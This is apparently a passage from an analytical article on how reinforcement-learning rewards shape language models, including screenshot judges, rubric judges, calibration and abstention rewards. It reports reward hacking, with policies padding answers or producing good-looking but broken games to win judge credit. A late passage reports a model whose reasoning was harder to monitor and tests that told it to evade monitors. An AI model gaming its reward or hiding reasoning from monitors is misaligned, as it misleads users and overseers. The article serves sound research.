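| All pages | 500 | 54.2 | 61.7 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 63.7 |

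Under the old reward, the larger model's score for games fell from 54.6 to 18.8. If the games that still worked averaged about 55, about two thirds of the 60 games must have scored zero. The overall score fell only from 60.5 to 59.6 because most other page types improved.

The games' scores fell by 9.7 points under the old screenshot judge and by 36 under the new scoring. The developers present this as evidence that the old judge obscured the damage, which is fair, but the 9.7-point fall also needs explaining. If training had simply replaced working games with better-looking broken ones, scores under the old judge should have risen. Perhaps the judge used for testing differed from the reward used in training, or updates on other page types made the games worse, but *CogEvol* doesn't settle this.

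The developers say both rewards raised the average for pages other than games by 3.2 points, but weighting the table by the number of pages gives 3.8 for the old reward and 3.2 for the new one. By either calculation, the new reward's 4.1-point lead over all pages comes entirely from games.

But the old reward also ignored whether simulations and diagrams worked, and those pages still improved when graded by a system that operates them. Some of their controls may have got worse while better looks made up the difference, but there was no collapse like the one in games. In line with the covariance rule, the developers' table supports the claim that an omitted quality falls when the outputs that score well tend to lack it. This is narrower than their own conclusion that "what the reward cannot measure, RL will quietly destroy".

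Games may be especially prone to this because many open on a title screen. A screenshot can then show an attractive, finished-looking page whose start button does nothing, whereas a screenshot of a simulation usually shows some of the simulation. This failure led the developers to add the gate. Broken pages were also common enough for the policy to learn from. The gate gave a zero to 12.5% of pages by the larger model's untuned base, and at that rate about two thirds of groups of eight outputs would contain at least one such page.

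A direct test of this explanation would compare the old reward's scores for working and broken games written before the page stage. If the broken games scored higher on average, the covariance rule would predict the fall. The developers report no such comparison. Their experiment gives good reason to think the old reward caused the damage, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

They also suggest that the new reward helps preserve the quality of the model's slides, because it discourages flashy pages with little substance. In the smaller model, the page stage lowered the slide score by 1.7 points with the new reward and 4.0 with the old one. In the larger model, it lowered the score by 1.1 points with either reward, so only one pair of runs supports the suggestion.

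### How far to trust the scores

HTML-500 uses the same scoring as the new reward, so a model trained on that reward has an advantage. Some of its gains could come from learning what the probe checks and what the judges score highly. But this advantage can't explain the collapse under the old reward. The larger model scored 54.6 on games before the page stage, when it had never trained on the new scoring. Six general-purpose models from other developers hadn't trained on it either, and they scored between 27.4 and 56.7. The old-reward model scored 18.8, well below its own starting point on the same test.

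The developers also compared the scoring with a human rater's judgment of 128 pages. The two rankings correlated at about 0.75, which is reasonably good. But the developers don't say that any of those pages came from a model trained on the new reward, and training on a score can weaken that score's agreement with human judgment.

Sixty games is a small sample, and the developers give no margins of error. Suppose individual game scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible when some games score zero and others around 60. The difference between two averages would then have a standard error of about 4.6 points. The gaps between the old and new rewards, 17 points for the smaller model and 39 for the larger, are much bigger than that. The gains over the starting models, 6.5 and 3.0 points, could easily be noise. The results are therefore strong evidence that the old reward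 made the games worse, but only weak evidence that the new one improved them over the starting models.

The same caution applies to the smallest categories. The larger model scored higher on coding exercises when trained with the old reward (59.1) than with the new one (53.6), but there were only 18 exercises, so the gap could be chance. The developers wonder whether the new reward grades code more harshly. That can't explain the gap, because both numbers come from the new scoring.

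Repeating a training run with a different random seed can also change the result, and the developers describe only one run per reward at each size. The results at the two sizes agree in direction, which makes the seed a less likely explanation. In a separate experiment, the developers trained the smaller model on slides and pages together, starting directly from SFT. Its games scored 53.6, which adds some support because they held up under a different training schedule.

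Another of the report's claims shows how much a result can depend on the scorer. The developers say that training the larger model only on slides improved its interactive pages by 10.4 points, which they take as a sign that the two tasks share skills. In the table of final results, however, the page score drops from 61.2 after SFT to 60.5 after the slide stage. When they discuss the table, the developers acknowledge the drop, which they give as 0.6 points, and conclude that pages need their own training. In the smaller model, the slide stage raised the page score by 1.4 points. The slide stage may have made the larger model's pages look better without making them work better, and an image-based score would count that as a large gain.

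### What human testers found

Testers also graded the interactive pages of complete generated courses by hand, in two rounds. The first round used a version trained with the old page reward, and the second used the finished 27-billion-parameter model. A page counted as unusable if testers couldn't enter it, saw a blank canvas or found that the main activity didn't work. Unusable pages fell from 6 of 24 in the first round to 3 of 30 in the second, and fully usable pages rose from 14 of 24 to 20 of 30.

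The clearest improvement was that the number of pages testers couldn't enter fell from two to zero. All eight games in the second round were playable on entry, but there is no matching figure for the first round.

The developers caution that the prompts differed between rounds and that the samples were small. If both versions had been equally reliable, at least six of the nine unusable pages would have fallen in the first round by chance about 14% of the time. The results agree with the automated tests but are weak evidence on their own.

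The second round also gives a reason to keep testing by hand. The program that operates the pages found no outright failures among the larger model's 500 benchmark pages, yet testers found three of 30 pages unusable. The prompts were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but people probably catch failures the program misses.

With the new reward, testers still found pages that mixed languages and elements that sometimes overlapped. The developers say the reward didn't fix these problems because it has no term for either. This explanation is plausible for mixed languages but less convincing for overlap, because one of the judges rates layout and other checks test for colliding elements on narrow screens.

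Even for mixed languages, the data show little. The share of pages with mixed languages fell from 25% (6 of 24) to 13% (4 of 30), and the share of unusable pages, which the new reward did target, fell from 25% to 10%. These samples are too small to show that the defects covered by the reward improved while the others didn't change. They also don't suggest that training made the language mixing worse, although it had made the old games worse.

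### A test on an outside benchmark

The developers also compared both versions of the larger model on EE-Eval, a public benchmark of 127 computer science topics. Each model writes an interactive explanation, and a language model describes the result as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. The score measures how closely this description matches an expert-validated one. The old-reward model scored 57.96 and the new-reward model 57.50.

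A near tie on EE-Eval is unsurprising given the other results. EE-Eval asks for explanations rather than games, and on HTML-500 the old reward did slightly better than the new one on pages other than games. EE-Eval therefore can't confirm or refute the collapse in games, but the near tie makes it harder to argue that the new reward produced better pages in general.

The developers also opened every page in a browser and recorded errors, which is a simpler check. Of the 127 pages from each model, 116 from the old-reward model and 123 from the new-reward model ran without errors. If the two models were equally reliable, a difference at least this large in favor of the new reward would occur about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that the new reward also made ordinary pages more reliable, and it is useful because neither model had trained on EE-Eval's score or on this exact error count.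 But a page can run without errors and still have controls that do nothing, so the check covers only part of what playability requires.

### Could anyone repeat it?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication or detailed criticism of the experiment. Repeating it would be difficult because CogEvol has released only the finished smaller model and a compressed copy of it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and neither of the models trained with the old reward. The developers also keep the benchmark requests and the judges' instructions private, partly so that nobody can train on them, although they will test other companies' models on request.

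CogEvol's model card points to public evaluation scripts and a guide for running the smaller model on a laptop. Anyone could generate a few hundred games with the released model and have people play them to check how good the model is. To check the effect of the reward, they would also need the version trained with the old reward, or would have to train both versions again.

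## Rubrics that list what an answer must contain

A medical explanation has no buttons to press, so developers who train models to write such answers often have a judge score them against a rubric written for the particular prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use one of several possible ways to combine the judge's decisions on the criteria:

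R = [Σ wₖgₖ (over wₖ > 0) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over wₖ < 0)] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Positive weights go to things the answer should have, and negative weights to faults it should avoid. The reward runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a parent asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. One answer gives the age range in a sentence. Another is much longer and wrongly says that the injury usually needs surgery. With invented weights, all positive, the scores might be:

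| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual age range, about one to four years | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains that a loose ligament allows the injury | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains no incorrect medical statement | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 7/12 = 0.58 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The judge has made no mistake, but the long answer gets the higher reward because the rubric puts little weight on errors. It puts none on length, so an answer that repeated everything would still get 0.83. If the short answer mentioned that toddlers have flexible joints, and the judge mistakenly counted this as explaining the ligament, its reward would also rise to 0.83.

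In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an experiment that separates these two problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results. On the model's medical answers before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and the stronger judge on 92.1%.

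### When the judge gives credit too easily

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

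This share can rise because false credits become more common or because the policy runs out of real improvements. In both cases, the training reward becomes a poor guide. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Similarly, on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. (Mahmoud and colleagues say that it lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from these scores is 19%.) By both measures, training with the weak judge still improved on the starting model, but stopping earlier would have produced a better one. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

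The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. GPT-5.4 described why each of 53,447 false credits had occurred, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification. In most of the rest, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of a specific claim.

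All of this assumes that the panel is the better grader, which is only partly justified. Medical and science experts graded answers to 200 prompts, and the panel members' agreement with them ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The stronger training judge scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so when the panel rejects a credit from that judge, it is unclear which is right. The weak judge scored lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The later fall on HealthBench is further evidence against it, although a model graded that test too.

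### A check that needs no judge

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which they compute from the policy alone. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten answers per prompt, and compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in view:

Δ = average per token of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt, rubric)]

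The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as it does with it. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical criteria, about twice the best score that a model trained with the weak judge achieved without seeing them.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. Developers could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. But it compares the policy's usual answers with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect faults the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, and by then judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

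### When the rubric leaves out the faults

To show this, the researchers compared the untrained model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the model trained under the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

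| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Replacing the weak training judge with the stronger one reduced the loss in overall quality but didn't eliminate it. The loss fell from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even with the stronger judge, the trained model in science won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

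The judges without the rubric, however, were told to count false claims and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, not their proportion. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average, so they could lose points for correctness even if each claim was as reliable as before. As answers to the same prompt included more of what the rubric listed, the number of wrong claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion didn't (−0.01). More errors in an answer are still bad for the patient who reads it, but they don't show that the model's knowledge got worse.

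It is also unknown whether doctors would share the panel's overall preference. The comparison with human experts covered only decisions about single criteria.

### Why the answers got worse

The researchers attribute this to the rubrics mostly rewarding answers for including things. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. The rubrics come from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints RubricHub's rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow. To get full credit, an answer needs a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice. The rubric also rewards brevity,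 but several other criteria make that difficult.

During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the panel's safety rating fell slightly. This fits the covariance rule. If longer answers score higher because they cover more criteria, training makes answers longer and less concise.

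Some of the evidence fits less well. Performance on the criteria that explicitly check for correct statements, which carry 3.6% of the weight, improved from 36.2% to 39.1% while the panel's rating for correctness fell. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model lost only 0.24 points in overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects there to HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. That could explain why judges with and without the rubric agree more often on HealthBench, but not why the ratings without a rubric fell less, because the model had trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases.

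Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance, so they haven't tested whether the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each setting with a single random seed. A direct test would add or strengthen penalties and repeat the training. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes two such changes as comparisons for its own method, which rewards precision. One adds two general criteria to every rubric, for factual correctness and for leaving out anything unnecessary. The other gives more weight to the existing criteria about faults.

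### Dropping criteria at random

Several methods published in 2026 try to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. Rubric Dropout keeps the rubric's text unchanged but leaves a random subset of its criteria out of the reward at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt in that step on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is left out.

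Suppose that training keeps each criterion with probability 1 − f. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an answer's advantage is on average (1 − f) times what the full rubric would give. Its variance is

f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where δₖ is the difference between the answer's result on criterion k and the group's average. So dropout doesn't change the direction of the average push. It adds noise, and adds most to answers whose lead depends on one heavy criterion. This also means that dropout can't supply a missing penalty. If long answers beat short ones on the full rubric, they also beat them on average across the random subsets.

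Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the models' answers to other prompts with other rubrics. Without dropout, the science score of the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, peaked at 67.5% and fell by 21.5 points by step 600. With about half the criteria dropped, it fell by 16.4 points. Dropout raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Peak scores with and without dropout were similar in medicine and 2.3 points apart in science, so dropout mainly helps developers who train past the peak. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same habit, added another 1.5 points in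 science and 0.8 in medicine for the largest model.

The medical gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. The two runs with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. These two runs had identical settings but differed by three points, which is as large as any of the medical gains from dropout. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, although it also comes from single runs.

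The effect on quality apart from any rubric is unknown, because the stronger judge also graded against rubrics. There are some signs that dropout reduces padding. Late in training without dropout, every science answer ran to the length limit, and answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. The models trained with dropout wrote more varied answers.

### Requiring evidence and revising the criteria

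*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focuses on vacuous credit, its term for a judge crediting a criterion when the answer lacks the required information. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. Of the answers each judge had originally credited, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. If GPT-5.5 really removed all the required content, then both judges usually gave credit without it.

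In MetaRubric, the judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. MetaRubric caps the reward at a score for how well evidence supports the whole answer, then multiplies it by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with a Q of zero loses half its reward. Q covers some of the qualities that fell in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

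After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often. It can also reword one unclear criterion, provided that the new wording agrees better with a panel of reference judgments and a separate review finds that its meaning hasn't changed. This rewording can't add a missing requirement.

On PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, MetaRubric raised the accuracy of three models by 6.0 to 20.4 points compared with ordinary GRPO on a fixed rubric. Much of this gain is available without changing the reward in this way, since the best of three other GRPO variants came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric. That difference is one to nine of the test's 500 questions, and Fan and Yoon trained each configuration once.

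The revised rubric is also no better than the original as a reward on its own. When Fan and Yoon trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the final rubric from the start, it scored 9.0 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric and 13.0 for the full method. They suggest that the benefit comes from adjusting the criteria as the policy's errors change, though other parts of the full method may also contribute. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points.

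PubMedQA accuracy measures quality without a rubric, but only narrowly, since it doesn't depend on whether an explanation is concise or relevant. Fan and Yoon kept the reward term for conciseness and relevance in every version they tested, so its own effect is unknown.

### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout, describes a way to find a rubric's missing criteria before any policy trains on it. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. In the paper's simplest example, the answer to a question about the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. A third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks, and a fourth checks that the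 revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out flawed answers. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

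They then trained three small models with these rubrics on 2,000 ordinary user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. The most relevant results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. Its scores can be corrected to remove the advantage of longer answers. With that correction, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 28.9% of comparisons before training, 30.2% after training on directly written rubrics and 33.6% after training with RubricArmor. A competing method had a higher win rate than RubricArmor before the correction, 40.0% against 39.6%, but only 31.9% after it. These results are the best evidence from the three methods that repairing a reward can improve answers in ways other than making them longer.

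Even the directly written rubrics improved the model by this measure, whereas judges without a rubric had preferred the untrained model in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different requests, rubrics, judges and amounts of training. With 128 requests per update and three passes through the data, RubricArmor's models received about 47 updates. Scores from stronger judges began to fall only after about 200 steps in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, and in the Rubric Dropout runs without dropout on the 8-billion-parameter model. RubricArmor's rubrics may hold up over 200 steps, but its experiments stopped too early to test this.

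## What is lost when only the right answer or the passed test counts

For mathematics and programming tasks, developers can replace the rubric with an answer checker or a test suite, and the reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because the reward depends only on the result, padding an answer gains little, but the reward also leaves out how sure the model claims to be and whether anyone can follow its reasoning. For programming tasks, it also leaves out much of what matters to the programmers who will maintain the code.

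### Stated confidence

Suppose a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right. Under a 0/1 reward, giving the answer earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing would still earn more on average if the chance were 1%. If the model also states its confidence, it earns the same whether it states 30% or 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

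R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy from 1950. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The derivative of this with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the average is highest when q equals p. For the answer with a 30% chance, the averages are:

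| Stated confidence | 0/1 reward | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.00 |

A model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, but it would earn exactly 0. An honest report earns p² on average, where p is the answer's chance of being right, so it earns more than 0 if the answer has any chance at all. This average grows with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. A logarithmic penalty, also common in forecasting, lacks this property. Under it, an honest report on the 30% answer would average −0.31, and the model would do better to be wrong on purpose, as it would for any answer with less than about a 65% chance. Damani and colleagues prove that penalties of this general kind avoid this problem if they are bounded, as the Brier score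 is.

To test the reward, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two passages, and they removed one or both from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

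| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other benchmarks | Calibration error on the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Prompting helped much less. When the researchers asked the model trained with the 0/1 reward to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

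Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Calibration error did rise on the other benchmarks, but on HotpotQA it fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The model trained with the 0/1 reward probably claimed near certainty about almost everything. A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, and the figures match this on all the benchmarks. Similar arithmetic puts the starting model's average confidence at about 93% on both HotpotQA and the others, so confidence rose by roughly the same amount everywhere, and calibration improved on HotpotQA only because many more answers were right. After training, the stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

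The results in mathematics were similar. The 0/1 reward lowered the calibration error from 0.39 to 0.26, and the Brier term lowered it to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. But on other subjects, the model trained with the Brier term was 1.6 points less accurate than the one trained without it. Damani and colleagues also tried a short round of SFT on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning. This improved calibration further but cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, a larger loss than the Brier term caused.

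### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but all the problems had answers, so declining never earned a reward. The researchers then tested the models on word problems that couldn't be solved from the information given. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training.

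In a second set of runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Another model, o3-mini, made these from ordinary problems, for example by deleting a number the solution needs. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99% of factual questions that have no answer, compared with 9% after ordinary training, although the training problems were all mathematical.

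After the repair, accuracy stayed at 72% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but fell from 90% to 85% on the easier GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 other competition problems. Flawed training data may have contributed to the declines. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged 87% of them properly unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved. All the tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the model also began declining factual questions it could have answered.

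This repair changed the data, but it also depended on the reward. In every run, the reward gave 1 for declining an unanswerable problem, but that rule had no effect when the training set contained no such problems. The number of unanswerable problems needed also varied by model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones raised the share of word problems declined only from 0% to 4%. The model learned to decline reliably when 30% were replaced.

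Another obvious remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and declining scores 0. Answering then beats declining on average only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% when λ is 4.5. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can miss this threshold badly. If a model starts by answering nearly everything, and its answers lose points on average, training makes it more likely to decline in general, even on questions it can answer. As answers become rare, the reward has less effect on the model. The effect of the KL penalty weakens by the same factor, so it doesn't bring the answers back. Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress. Within ten updates in one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters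 stopped answering questions it could still solve.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one output in a group of eight gives a wrong answer and the other seven decline, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. A lone right answer gets +2.65. Once answers are rare, the size of the penalty has no effect, and the model learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, rather than the 82% that a penalty of 4.5 should require.

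Che and colleagues recommend a reward like that of Damani and colleagues. The model must always answer and state its confidence, and developers decide afterwards which answers to withhold. In their experiments, this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. Their proofs cover simplified policies rather than an ordinary transformer, but the experiments give developers who penalize errors in training a good reason to track how often the model answers.

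### Readable reasoning

Models trained with RLVR usually write out their reasoning before the final answer, but a reward for the answer does not measure how readable that reasoning is. The best-known case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek links the mixing to the base model's training text, which was in several languages, especially English and Chinese. The company had avoided learned reward models because it found that a policy could exploit them in large-scale training, but the more reliable checks it used instead gave the model no incentive to keep to one language.

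For the next model, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added a reward for using one language consistently. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's assessment that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the output more readable. Because R1 used both the new examples and the new reward, we can't tell from its improvement how much each contributed.

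In a much smaller experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 school mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. The researcher asked the model to put each final answer between special tags. One run rewarded only the tags, another rewarded the right number anywhere in the output, and a third combined the two, weighting the number 0.7 and the tags 0.3.

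| Reward | Correct format, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438, 1.000 | 0.228, 0.025 |
| Right number only | 0.390, 0.062 | 0.258, 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390, 0.838 | 0.258, 0.325 |

In both runs with a single reward, the unrewarded quality collapsed. With the combined reward, both qualities improved, and accuracy rose almost as much as when it alone was rewarded. In the run that rewarded only format, accuracy had already dropped to 0.060 by step 20, when 97% of outputs had the right format. Perhaps the tags were easier to place correctly when the model skipped the working, but the experiment didn't test this.

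The researcher ran each version once and tested it on 50 problems, so small differences mean little, but the collapses are too large to be sampling noise. The collapses may not occur in other models. In a preliminary run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the right number raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 23.0% to 39.8%.

Readable reasoning also matters for safety, because developers monitor it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

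The decline can't count as evidence about rewards that look only at final results until someone isolates its cause. OpenAI names no training cause, and the architecture may have changed as well. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. The safety experts it interviewed worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, and didn't claim that looping had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

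### Variety of solutions

A reward for correctness gives two correct solutions the same score, so it doesn't reward the policy for keeping both. The policy can also lose solutions it rarely samples. Shang and colleagues' analysis of policy gradient implies that when two outputs earn the same reward, the more common one gains probability faster.

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is above 99%. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, the model solves eight of the problems in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen to 72%, but its pass@64 has fallen to 80%. The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is better for a user who can generate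 64 attempts and reliably pick out a correct one.

Researchers disagree about how well this describes real training. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out both positions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. On the skeptical side, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models' lead over the base model often shrinks when the base model gets the same number of attempts. Other researchers report that training removes more solutions from the model's range than it adds. Skeptics conclude that RLVR mostly makes the model better at choosing among things it could already do.

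The ProRL paper, by contrast, reported that a model trained for longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets, found solutions that sampling from the base model didn't reach. The gains were largest where the base model had struggled. A study by He and colleagues traced part of the loss of variety to GRPO's tendency to reinforce outputs that are already likely. When they gave extra reward to unlikely correct proofs and trained for longer, the model did better at proving theorems when given several attempts. If such changes work generally, the narrowing comes from particular training methods and not from RLVR itself.

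Results from 2026 haven't settled the matter. Tu and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which a model trained on new variations of problems made gains that were hard to match by sampling from the base model. They also cite 2026 studies in which SFT or training on another model's outputs, followed by RLVR, did better than GRPO alone, and they take this as a sign that reinforcement learning works within what the model has already learned.

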